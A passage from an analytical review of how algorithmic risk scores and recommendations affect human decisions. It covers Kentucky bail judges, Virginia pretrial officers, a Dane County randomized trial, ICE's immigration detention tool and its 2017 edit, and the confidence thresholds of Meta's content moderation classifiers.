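| Low/moderate cut-off (label differs; recommendation never differs) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Part of the 6.2-point change could come from judges hearing the words "moderate" and "high" for the first time, rather than from the recommendation. Before the law, some judges never heard the risk level, and afterwards all of them were supposed to. The lower cut-off helps to estimate how often judges heard the level before the law, because the recommendation was the same on both sides of it. If the level had the same effect whenever a judge heard it, judges must have heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9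 divided by 9.9).

Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation at the upper cut-off and *L* the effect of the label there. Judges newly heard the label in the remaining 20% of cases, so

6.2 = *R* + 0.2 × *L*.

*L* is at most 8.1 percentage points, because 80% of it cannot exceed the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. *R* is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Since 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14 got lenient bail, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail at the margin by 30–40%.

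That range assumes the 80% is exact, although that figure is based partly on the short period before the law. If judges had been hearing the label in only half of cases, then by the same arithmetic *L* could be as high as 13 points and *R* could be about zero.

In a third test, which does not depend on the 80% figure, Albright looked at defendants facing misdemeanour charges who had no points on the checklist, about 7% of all cases. Judges could tell that these people were low risk without a label, because their records contained nothing to discuss. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This result is the most persuasive, because it is hard to see what the judges could have learned from the score. The test assumes that nothing else in the law made judges more lenient towards minor offenders in particular.

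### Whether the recommendation informs judges or protects them

Albright compares two theories of why a recommendation would change a judge's decision. In the first, it works only by giving the judge information about risk. A judge who already knows that a defendant is a moderate risk learns nothing from a recommendation based on that same risk level, so bail decisions should not change. In the second, the recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended the release.

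The second theory starts from a lopsided set of incentives. A judge who releases someone without money bail looks careless if that person is arrested again. A judge who sets money bail does not face the same criticism, and nobody can check whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well outside. Let *m* be the chance of misconduct after lenient bail and *M* what that misconduct would cost the judge. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* what detaining someone costs the judge. The judge sets money bail when

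*m* > (*q* × *D*) / *M*.

Suppose money bail leads to detention 60% of the time, *D* is 1 and *M* is 4. The judge then demands money from anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 15%. If the recommendation halves the blame, *M* falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 30%. A defendant with a 20% chance of misconduct is now released without money bail, though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed. McLaughlin and Spiess's model is similar, but in it the official incurs an extra penalty for going against a recommendation.

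The Kentucky data fit the blame theory much better than the information theory. The rate of lenient bail rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13, and hardly changed among high-risk defendants. But other explanations would produce the same pattern. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. They may have taken it as information about how much risk the public would accept, rather than about the defendant. Or they may have wanted to avoid the small effort of giving a spoken reason for overriding it on a short call. Albright does not measure blame directly. The paper describes its results as "consistent with" the blame theory, and they do not support a much stronger claim.

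The supporting anecdotes are mixed. Albright mentions New York judges who said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, but a recommendation, unlike a law, does not force a judge's decision. In Milwaukee, critics called for the district attorney's removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, and some objected that the bail decision did not match his risk assessment. One study found that judges became harsher after a local defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a violent crime. This is also suggestive, since the news gave them no information about the person in front of them.

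Blame avoidance doesn't easily explain why the effect Stevenson found faded, since a judge in 2016 could have pointed to the legislature just as easily as a judge in 2011. Perhaps judges had learned that the excuse gave them little protection, or perhaps the change of tool matters more than it seems. A more direct test of the theory would compare judges about to face an election with judges who had years left in office.

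### Race and the overriding of moderate scores

The only recommendation in House Bill 463 was for leniency, so every override left the defendant worse off. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), an earlier paper by the same economist, examined whose recommendations Kentucky judges overrode. *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, an article in Criminal Legal News, describes a 2019 study that is apparently the same one, though the article credits it to Stevenson. According to the article, judges in the study were more likely to ignore the release recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for white defendants at the same level. The article attributes this to judges reading "moderate" as close to low for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants.

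Court records can't confirm that explanation, since they contain the decision but not the conversation that led to it. A "moderate" label also covers anyone from 6 to 13 points, so two defendants with the same label could have quite different records. Still, the finding contrasts with Allegheny County, where staff who departed from the tool seem to have narrowed the racial gap. Because human discretion apparently reduced a disparity in one system and added to one in the other, a general policy of encouraging or discouraging overrides could do harm.

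### What pretrial officers do before the judge decides

In *Overriding (In)justice* (2024), Riley found that pretrial officers often influence both the risk score and the recommendation before a judge hears either. Studies of judges usually take the score as given, so they don't capture this influence. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services: 26 supervisors and data analysts across 11 states, and 48 people in Virginia, including 16 public defenders. Riley also watched officers at work in eight jurisdictions. The interviews cannot show how common each practice is, but they show what is possible under rules that look strict on paper.

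Some of the variation comes from vague questions. One question on Virginia's tool is whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week, including people paid informally, while a colleague in the same office required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The manual's examples of a history of drug abuse include treatment "in the past", with no limit on how far back to look. Another officer admitted changing the employment and drug use answers when a defendant was close to the cut-off, to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes keeping the better result.

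Defendants can also end up without a score. Virginia's officers must interview them in jail, and some officers suspected that jail staff were falsely reporting that defendants had refused, to avoid arranging the interview. According to a public defender, courts then held the missing interview against the client, so some defendants may have been penalized for refusals they never made.

Virginia's officers can formally override the recommendation if they explain why in writing, but state guidelines ask them not to do so in more than 15% of cases. An officer who has reached that limit is supposed to follow the recommendation in the next case regardless of its facts, which makes the tool closer to a rule. Officers can avoid a formal override by leaving the recommendation unchanged and writing a note about aggravating circumstances for the judge, but the state's records would then show that they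 agreed with the tool. One officer who often used formal overrides said the state had questioned him about it but never punished him.

Of the sources here, Riley's interviews also come closest to direct evidence about blame. Several officers refused to recommend release for people accused of rape or child sexual abuse, even when the tool did. One said of such cases, "let the judge override me", so that a later crime could not "come back on pretrial". After prosecutors made officers feel personally responsible for the tool's recommendations, another office printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was computer-generated and did not reflect anyone's professional opinion.

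These officers behaved differently from the judges in Albright's model, though for a similar reason. In the cases they feared most, they departed from recommendations to release because those recommendations gave them too little protection from blame. Fear of blame can therefore make people either more or less likely to follow a recommendation, depending on which decision would look worse in the press. Other officers had reasons unrelated to blame. One kept homeless heroin users in jail because she thought they would die outside, a danger that the score does not measure.

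Judges also use risk scores unevenly at sentencing. *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, reports that Virginia judges vary widely in how they use a risk assessment, even though reformers have held the state up as a national model.

### The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

A philanthropic foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky adopted in 2013. The assessment uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender, and requires no interview. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of new violent crime. A separate formula, the Decision-Making Framework, combines these results with local policies and resources to produce a recommendation.

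Dane County, which includes Madison, tested the package from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court commissioner (the judicial officer who sets bail there) and the lawyers on both sides received the scores and recommendation in only a random half of first hearings. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, calls this the first randomised trial in the field of how risk assessments affect judges.

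PBS Wisconsin followed one hearing from 2018. The defendant faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The commissioner, Brian Asmus, called it a "close call" and followed the recommendation to release him without requiring money or setting conditions. The man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but in October he broke his promise. The recommendation could have been counted as a success or a failure depending on the month someone checked.

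Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Readers can use the study's counts to calculate how often commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation, including in cases where the commissioners never saw it.

| Recommendation | Matching decisions when the commissioner did not see it | Matching decisions when the commissioner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
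| Release without payment | 85% | 89% |
| All cases | 70% | 76% |

The last column shows that commissioners agreed with the tool in three-quarters of cases, but they would have made the same decision without it in most of those. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. It did not make commissioners harsher overall. They imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the tool, although it recommended cash bail in over a third. They seem to have changed which defendants had to pay, but hardly changed how many.

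The next question is whether the changed decisions were better. The selective labels problem affects bail as it does child protection, but randomisation offers a way round it. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: release without payment for someone who then offends, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved. Let *F* be the share of all defendants in the first group, *C* the share who get cash bail, and *P* the share who would offend if everyone were released without payment. The total share of mistakes works out as

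2*F* + *C* − *P*.

Courts can observe *F* and *C* but not *P*. Because the tool was assigned to hearings at random, *P* should be about the same in both halves of the trial, and it cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other. The method requires that defendants did not know whether the commissioner had seen the score, since knowing might have changed their behaviour.

By this measure the tool made no difference to accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that making its recommendation binding in Dane County would have been worse than leaving the decision to people, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more defendants who posed no problem. Replacing the commissioner with a large language model also produced worse results.

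The final results were similar. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 58% were released without payment when the commissioner did not have the tool, and 45% when the commissioner did. Commissioners mostly set bail of $500 or less instead. But 28% of defendants in the group with the tool were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool also had no measurable effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

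Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The scores did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low ones. Bail itself may also have had little influence on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without payment but not if they had to post a small sum. If that is right, even perfect predictions could not have done much good, because the bail decision hardly affected whether defendants misbehaved.

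The trial does not test Albright's theory, because commissioners received the scores and the recommendation together. It also covered only one county, where a small number of people made the decisions. Danser and colleagues are studying the tool elsewhere, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a related Utah trial to assess and improve it.

Dane County turned a temporary experiment with the PSA into normal practice before anyone knew whether the tool worked. In a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), a county policy manager, announced that the county would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The final results came out four years later. The tool did no measurable harm in the meantime, and it remained advisory.

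### Binding requirements, and Kentucky's rules today

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, changed its cash bail requirements for most misdemeanours. The share of people arrested for misdemeanours there who had a cash bond fell from more than 85% in 2015 to about 14% later, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety*. The share who stayed in jail until their case ended fell from over 60% to about 10%.

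Kentucky's recommendation changed judges' decisions much less. By Albright's figures, even among misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors, about one in five still did not get lenient bail after House Bill 463. Kentucky and Harris County differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, and the Harris County numbers are a simple before-and-after. But the drop of about 70 points there is far larger than the effect of a recommendation in Kentucky or Dane County, and the difference between advising judges and binding them probably explains a good part of that gap.

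Kentucky has standardised how risk scores are calculated more than how bail decisions are made. Riley reports that state-run call centres now calculate the Public Safety Assessment, which leaves local officers fewer chances to adjust the answers. But the state's Supreme Court also has officers write reports on each defendant's finances, past conduct and history of drug use, which lets the officers argue for or against the recommendation.

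Three legislators proposed going further in the Kentucky General Assembly's *AN ACT relating to pretrial release* (2025). The bill would have amended the state's pretrial-release statute to limit money bail to certain high-risk defendants and create a separate hearing for detaining people considered too dangerous to release. It went to the House Judiciary Committee on 4 February and had not advanced by late July.

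## Immigration detention and the removal of the release recommendation

In June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants, edited its risk assessment software to remove the release recommendation. Kentucky's legislature had passed a law to attach a recommendation to a risk score, but ICE made its change without announcing it. Reuters reported the change a year later.

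After an arrest, ICE decides whether to hold the person while an immigration court considers deportation. The law requires detention for some groups and lets ICE detain anyone else, release them on a bond of at least $1,500 or release them without payment. To be released, the person has to satisfy an officer that they are not dangerous and will attend their hearings. No judge takes part at this stage. A detainee can ask an immigration judge to review the decision, but lawyers in New York said their clients waited weeks or months for a meaningful hearing.

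### How the tool works

ICE introduced its Risk Classification Assessment in January 2013, after a 2009 review of its detention system, according to *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. ICE was then tracking more than 1.8 million people in deportation proceedings and had funding for 34,000 detention beds, so it needed a way to decide whom to detain.

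An officer asks the detained person dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. The tool considers factors such as family ties, as The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* explains, and has a separate module for vulnerabilities such as medical problems. It rates both the danger to the public and the risk of flight as low, medium or high. It originally went on to recommend one of four outcomes:

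- detention without bond
- detention with the option of release on bond
- release under supervision
- no recommendation, with the decision left to a supervisor

The officer and a supervisor then accept or override the recommendation. ICE has stressed in court that the supervisor makes the final decision.

Reformers hoped the tool would reduce detention. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* says it was meant to train officers and strongly discourage them from detaining low-risk people. But from July 2012 to December 2013 the tool recommended release in only 0.6% of cases, and officials frequently overrode even those recommendations, according to Defense One (2018). The inspector general concluded in 2015 that the tool was "not effective in determining which aliens to release". In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) published the tool's method for the first time and argued that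 it tracked political preferences about enforcement rather than risk.

### How ICE removed two of the four recommendations

ICE edited the tool often. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, counts 19 successive versions. It argues that the algorithm and the preferences of officers and supervisors adjusted to each other during those years.

The best evidence on the later edits comes from ICE records that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, analysed 20,433 decisions that ICE's New York City field office made between January 2013 and September 2019. Hausman, a political scientist and former American Civil Liberties Union lawyer, prepared the analysis for people suing ICE, but he used the agency's own data.

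The tool last recommended bond in New York on 13 February 2015. Until then, it had done so in 21% of cases. It last recommended release on 5 June 2017. Before that date, it recommended release for 69% of the people it rated low on both danger and flight risk. Afterwards, it recommended release for none of the 322 people with those ratings.

VICE's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* cites a Reuters report that ICE changed the tool to conform to President Trump's "zero tolerance" stance. It also quotes a statement in which ICE confirmed that the release option had been removed but said the tool could still make bond recommendations. This seems to conflict with the New York records, which contain no bond recommendation in the 11,185 cases after February 2015.

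### What the change did to release decisions

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) estimates the effect of the June 2017 edit on ICE's decisions by comparing those made just before the edit with those made just after it, a method called regression discontinuity in time. People whom ICE arrested in late May and mid-June should be much alike, so a sudden jump in its decisions probably comes from something that changed on or around the date of the edit.

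The chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. ICE had also cut by two-thirds the share of cases that the tool referred to a supervisor. With fewer referrals and no release recommendations, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

Before the edit, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people, but almost none of its recommendations to detain them. They therefore released almost no one unless the tool recommended something other than detention, and the edit made such recommendations much rarer. Officers departed from detention recommendations slightly more often after the change, but supervisors offset this by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

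Hausman suggests that this pattern may arise because the officers, unlike bail judges, answer to supervisors and so lack independence. Hausman knows of no other setting in which decision-makers almost never overrode a tool's advice to detain. However, Allegheny County's screeners also have supervisors, and they often overrode automatic recommendations to investigate. The pattern does not look like automation bias, since officers who trusted the tool blindly would also have followed its advice to release.

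ICE officers already treated advice to detain almost as a rule, so management could change detention policy by making the tool give that advice more often. Hausman concludes that "the software change accomplished a policy change" and suggests that agencies should make such changes openly.

Press coverage sometimes overstated the effect of removing the release recommendation. VICE linked the change to a more than threefold rise in the number of immigrants ICE detained in 2017. But if releases fall from 10% to 5% of decisions, detentions rise only from about 90% to 95%, so most of any such increase must have come from ICE arresting more people or different people.

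The study also cannot show how much of the fall came from removing the recommendation, because ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the 2017 edit reclassified long-term residents of the country as high risks. An officer who used to see "low flight risk, release" might now see "high flight risk, detain", and either change could have affected the decision. Albright could separate the two effects in Kentucky because the scoring there stayed the same when the recommendation was introduced.

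The New York figures are consistent with that. The tool rated 155 of 1,003 people (15%) low on both risks between January and 5 June 2017, but 89 of 1,966 (5%) in the rest of the year (calculated by subtraction from Hausman's tables). The number of people rated low-risk fell even though the office was handling more cases each month. A change in scoring is the simpler explanation, though a change in whom ICE arrested could have contributed.

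The study's method would also wrongly credit the software with the effect of any instruction that managers gave officers in the same week. The people suing ICE in New York alleged something similar, saying that the field office adopted a blanket detention policy at about the time of the edit.

### New York before and after the edit

Hausman said in a court declaration that the tool's changed recommendations "precipitated" the change in New York's decisions, but the yearly figures suggest a more complicated history. The table splits 2017 at the date of the edit, again by subtracting Hausman's totals from one another.

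| Period | Low-risk people: tool recommended release | Low-risk people: ICE detained without bond | All cases: ICE detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 37% | 44% | 60% |
| 2014 | 71% | 35% | 60% |
| 2015 | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| 2016 | 73% | 58% | 94% |
| January to 5 June 2017 | 95% | 79% | 96% |
| 6 June to December 2017 | 0% | 96% | 98% |
| 2018 | 0% | 97% | 99% |
| January to September 2019 | 0% | 96% | 98% |

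"Low-risk" here means low on both danger and flight risk.

Most of the overall rise in detention came in 2015, the year the tool stopped recommending bond. That change cannot fully explain the rise, because the detention rate also more than doubled for low-risk people, for whom the tool had never recommended bond. The office's caseload also halved that year, so it may have been arresting a different mix of people.

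In early 2017, the tool recommended release for 148 of 155 low-risk people, but ICE detained 123 of the 155 without bond. Officers were already disregarding most release recommendations before the edit removed them. After the edit, the share of all cases ending in release or bond dropped from 4.4% to 1.6%. That is a large proportional fall, but much smaller than the drop from 29% to under 2% found by treating January 2013 to June 2017 as a single period.

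Once the tool could no longer recommend release, it usually left decisions about low-risk people in New York to a supervisor rather than recommending detention. In 2018 it did this for 144 of 163 low-risk people, and ICE still detained 158 of the 163. Because there was no release recommendation to override, the office could detain nearly everyone without going against the tool.

### *Velesaca v. Decker*

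Two detained men, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui, sued ICE's New York field office in February 2020 on behalf of everyone it was holding without bond under its discretionary powers. They alleged that the office had an unannounced "No-Release Policy". ICE denied having such a policy and did not argue that one would be lawful, so the case depended on whether a policy could exist without any document setting it out.

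ICE justified its decisions rather than its software. William Joyce, the office's deputy director, said that officers considered each person individually. He said most people were denied release because most had criminal records or charges, as did 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office arrested in fiscal year 2019. He also said that more people nationwide were missing their hearings after release. ICE's lawyers offered two signs of human judgement: the tool was referring more cases to supervisors, and staff were departing from its recommendations more often.

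In 2020, Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected these arguments in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (the same case under another defendant's name). He reasoned that more referrals to supervisors did not explain why so few people were being released. Criminal records could explain a sudden change only if they had suddenly become more common. ICE did not claim that they had, and the evidence showed that the office was arresting more people with no criminal background. Hellerstein wrote that "the agency cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". He found that the plaintiffs would likely prove the policy existed, and he did not think they needed a written rule to do so. He refused to order ICE to give more weight to disabilities, because the plaintiffs had no comparable data on them.

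The injunction barred the office from using stricter release practices than those it had applied before 6 June 2017. This was a weak standard if it meant the months just before the edit, because the office was already detaining 96% of people without bond. The two sides disagreed about how to carry out the order before the judge had published his full opinion. Later that year the plaintiffs' lawyers accused ICE of still using the altered tool.

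The parties settled in March 2022. ICE agreed to make an individual decision in every covered case but maintained in the settlement that it had never had a no-release policy (Documented, *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities*, 2022). Officers had to consider alternatives to detention, take account of disabilities and document their reasoning, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers (The Bronx Defenders, *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*).

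The settlement made almost no difference to the number of people released. From March 2022 to February 2025 the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%, according to Newsday. On 7 August 2025 Hellerstein ruled that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way" and ordered it to comply. He told ICE and the plaintiffs' lawyers to draw up a compliance plan, and extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply. Anne Venhuizen, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told City Limits that "what compliance looks like isn't clear". A court can require officers to consider release and record their reasons, but proving that an officer who fills in the form has considered release is much harder.

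### The tool since 2022

ICE was still using the tool in fiscal year 2023, but unevenly. HSToday, a trade publication, summarises a June 2024 inspector general's report that found ICE had skipped the assessment for 33% of the people it detained that year. The New York office completed it every time, and the Denver office only about a quarter of the time. Officers in Houston said that each office could "do things their way". The office responsible for overseeing the tool had closed in January 2017, five months before the release recommendation was removed, and ICE had not given the job to anyone else.

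In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 3% of the people whom the tool recommended detaining. The inspector general sampled those releases and found that 71% lacked an adequate written justification. ICE agreed to produce formal guidance by November 2024. Like Allegheny County's reviews of overrides, checks that cover only releases would push officers towards following the tool.

In July 2025 ICE adopted a much broader detention policy, this time in writing. In a memo, its acting director told staff that the law required them to detain all "applicants for admission", a term the government applied even to people who had entered the country unlawfully many years before. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE Issues Memo Eliminating Bond Hearings for Undocumented Immigrants* lists a first court order against the policy within three weeks, whereas the plaintiffs in *Velesaca* did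 not sue until almost three years after the 2017 edit. By June 2026, the federal appeals courts covering Texas and Minnesota had accepted ICE's reading of the law, while those covering New York and Florida had rejected it.

It is unclear whether ICE has restored the release recommendation or how widely it still uses the tool. Neither matters much where ICE treats detention as mandatory, because officers then have almost no discretion over release.

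## Meta's moderation classifiers and their confidence thresholds

ICE's tool advised an officer, who made the decision. On Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, software makes most removal decisions itself, and Meta can change the score at which the software acts without changing its published rules. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires it to publish, the company removed 23.8 million posts and other unpaid items from Facebook in the European Union in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. Outsiders learn how the system works mainly from the Oversight Board, a panel of human rights experts that Meta created to hear appeals against its decisions.

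### How a post moves through the system

If Meta's software detects a possible violation in a post someone is about to publish, it shows a warning and lets them edit the post first. More than 100 million items triggered these warnings during 12 weeks in 2023, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024).

Meta screens posts in three ways. Rate limits block accounts that act too fast, which is typical of bots. Matching software compares each post with banks of items that Meta has already judged, and usually removes copies of the violating ones. Classifiers estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule, so they can catch material that nobody has reviewed. Depending on the result, the software leaves the post alone, removes it, demotes it (shows it to fewer people) or sends it to a human reviewer. Posts move up the review queue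 if they look likely to break a rule, could do serious harm or are spreading quickly.

A removal can also count against the account, because Meta uses an account's history of violations to decide on harsher penalties, such as a temporary ban on posting. The Oversight Board warns that automated removals can accumulate fast enough to disable an account. Users can ask Meta for another review and, if that fails, may be able to appeal to the Board. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech. Eight in ten of the users who appealed explained the context of their post through a feature the Board had asked for, and a third of them said the post was a joke.

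The software's share of the work depends heavily on the rule. These are Meta's figures for Facebook in the EU from January to June 2025, with percentages calculated from its counts:

| Rule | Items removed | Removed automatically | Appeals | Appeals that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
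| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
| All rules, including others | 23.8 million | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35% |

Spam accounts for much of the automation. Without it, the automated share falls to 66%. People still make most of the removal decisions about bullying and incitement, where the meaning of a post depends on who is talking to whom. Some of the appeals and restorations relate to removals from earlier months, so the percentages in the last column are approximate.

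### Turning "remove hate speech" into a number

Reviewers apply Meta's written rule against hate speech to individual posts and label the ones that break it. A classifier learns from thousands of those labels and scores each new post by how likely it is to break the rule. Meta chooses the threshold scores at which the software acts, which are not part of the written rule. There may be more than one threshold. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate speech classifiers that sent posts to a reviewer at a lower confidence level and removed them automatically only at a very high one.

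Before launching a classifier, Meta runs it in a trial mode that only logs what it would have done, and people check its accuracy on current posts. This is a sensible test, but it does not determine where the threshold should be.

Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 comments, 1,000 of which are hateful. (The numbers are invented.) Moving the removal threshold has these effects:

| Removal threshold | Comments removed | Harmless comments removed | Precision | Hateful comments left up |
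|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 97% | 903 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 28 | 91% | 728 |
| 0.40 | 1,300 | 428 | 67% | 128 |

All three rows are consistent with a policy to "remove hate speech". Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.40 removes 1,000 more comments, 400 of which are harmless. Only 60% of the additional removals are correct, so the overall precision of 67% makes the change look better than it is.

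Changing a threshold does little to fix errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. Instagram's nudity classifier once removed a Brazilian post that showed the symptoms of breast cancer, although Meta's rules allow nipples in medical material and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. The classifier may well have identified nudity correctly, but the rule also depended on whether the context was medical. After the Oversight Board's decision, Meta improved the software's ability to read text in images. Over 30 days in 2023, this helped send 2,500 items to human reviewers that the software would previously have removed.

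### One reviewer's mistake in a matching bank

Matching banks can turn a single human judgement into a rule for every copy of an image, without a confidence score for each rule. In one Oversight Board case, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of prohibited material. The software then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but each successful appeal restored only one post. The cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

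The Board said that such a high success rate should have triggered a review. Meta now says that it monitors how often users appeal and win, and that people re-examine a bank entry if the numbers look abnormal, but it doesn't give the threshold for abnormal. In the first half of 2025, 94% of EU appeals against removals under Facebook's cybersecurity rule led to restoration, close to the rate for the cartoon. This suggests that the software was making some mistake repeatedly, but not that most of the 1.6 million removals under the rule were wrong, since only about 41,000 led to an appeal and people who post malicious links have little reason to complain.

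### October 2023: lower thresholds during the war in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence thresholds at which its classifiers identified and removed posts. The change covered four policies (violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment) and applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Oversight Board confirms the change but doesn't give the thresholds before or after it, so the percentages in press reports at the time, which concerned hiding comments, remain unconfirmed.

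According to the Board, the change made Meta less likely to miss violating posts but led to "drastic removal of non-violating content". The Board does not quantify either effect. In one case, Meta's software removed a video showing the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, then rejected the user's appeal. Both decisions were based on a classifier score and neither was reviewed by a person, so the appeal was not a check on the score. This is the last step on Albright's four-step scale, where the score determines the outcome.

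In another case, Meta restored a video of hostages Hamas had kidnapped, but put it behind a warning screen, limited it to adults and kept it out of recommendations. The Board doubted that this was proportionate for a post of public interest. Users may find such restrictions harder to notice than a removal, and classifiers impose nearly all of them in some categories. According to Meta, EU users won 59% of their appeals against the demotion of violent or graphic posts in early 2025.

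One can reasonably argue for lowering thresholds during a war, because missing a call to violence may do more harm than usual, which would justify acting at a lower probability of harm. But wrongful removals also do more harm in a war, when people need to see the news, and footage that documents an atrocity can look much like footage that celebrates one. The Board mainly criticized Meta for improvising. It wanted a consistent, public approach to conflicts so that people would know what they could post.

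The same threshold can also have different effects in different languages. Kayyali cites a Facebook document, leaked in 2020, that reported that algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time". It isn't clear what the 77% is a percentage of, but the classifier was performing badly on any reading. Lowering its threshold would add more mistakes than lowering a good classifier's threshold by the same amount.

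### January 2025: higher thresholds and fewer removals

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would move in the opposite direction and tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali). This time Meta told the public that it was raising the thresholds, but not by how much. It also stopped scanning for less serious violations unless a user reported them, and loosened its rules on hate speech.

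Meta's first report after the change showed fewer removals and half as many mistakes, but more violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By the summer, Meta said it had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75% (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, 2025).

The number of mistakes can fall without the software getting better. In the invented example, keeping the same classifier but raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts wrongful removals by 89% and leaves another 175 hateful comments up. Social Media Today similarly objects that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. It adds that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%.

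Precision is a better measure because it accounts for how much Meta removes. Meta first published global precision figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. By the middle of 2026, it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period.

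Without a global figure from before January 2025, nobody outside Meta can tell how much the higher thresholds improved precision. Even with that figure, the comparison would be difficult because Meta judges removals against its own rules. If it loosens a rule, a removal that would have counted as correct in 2024 can count as a mistake in 2025. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having people re-examine a sample of the items it acted on. The estimate therefore doesn't account for harmful posts that stayed up.

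Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. People posted hundreds of billions of items in those three months, most of which nobody would have considered removing. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives the counts behind the percentage as over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

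Meta tracks harm that its systems miss by publishing prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people see breaks its rules. It says prevalence has remained consistent in most areas. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from about 0.19% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.15% in the fourth, then rose to 0.20% by mid-2026. Meta attributes the rise to world events. The estimate can also change when Meta trains its reviewers differently, as it did in 2025, because they then label the samples differently.

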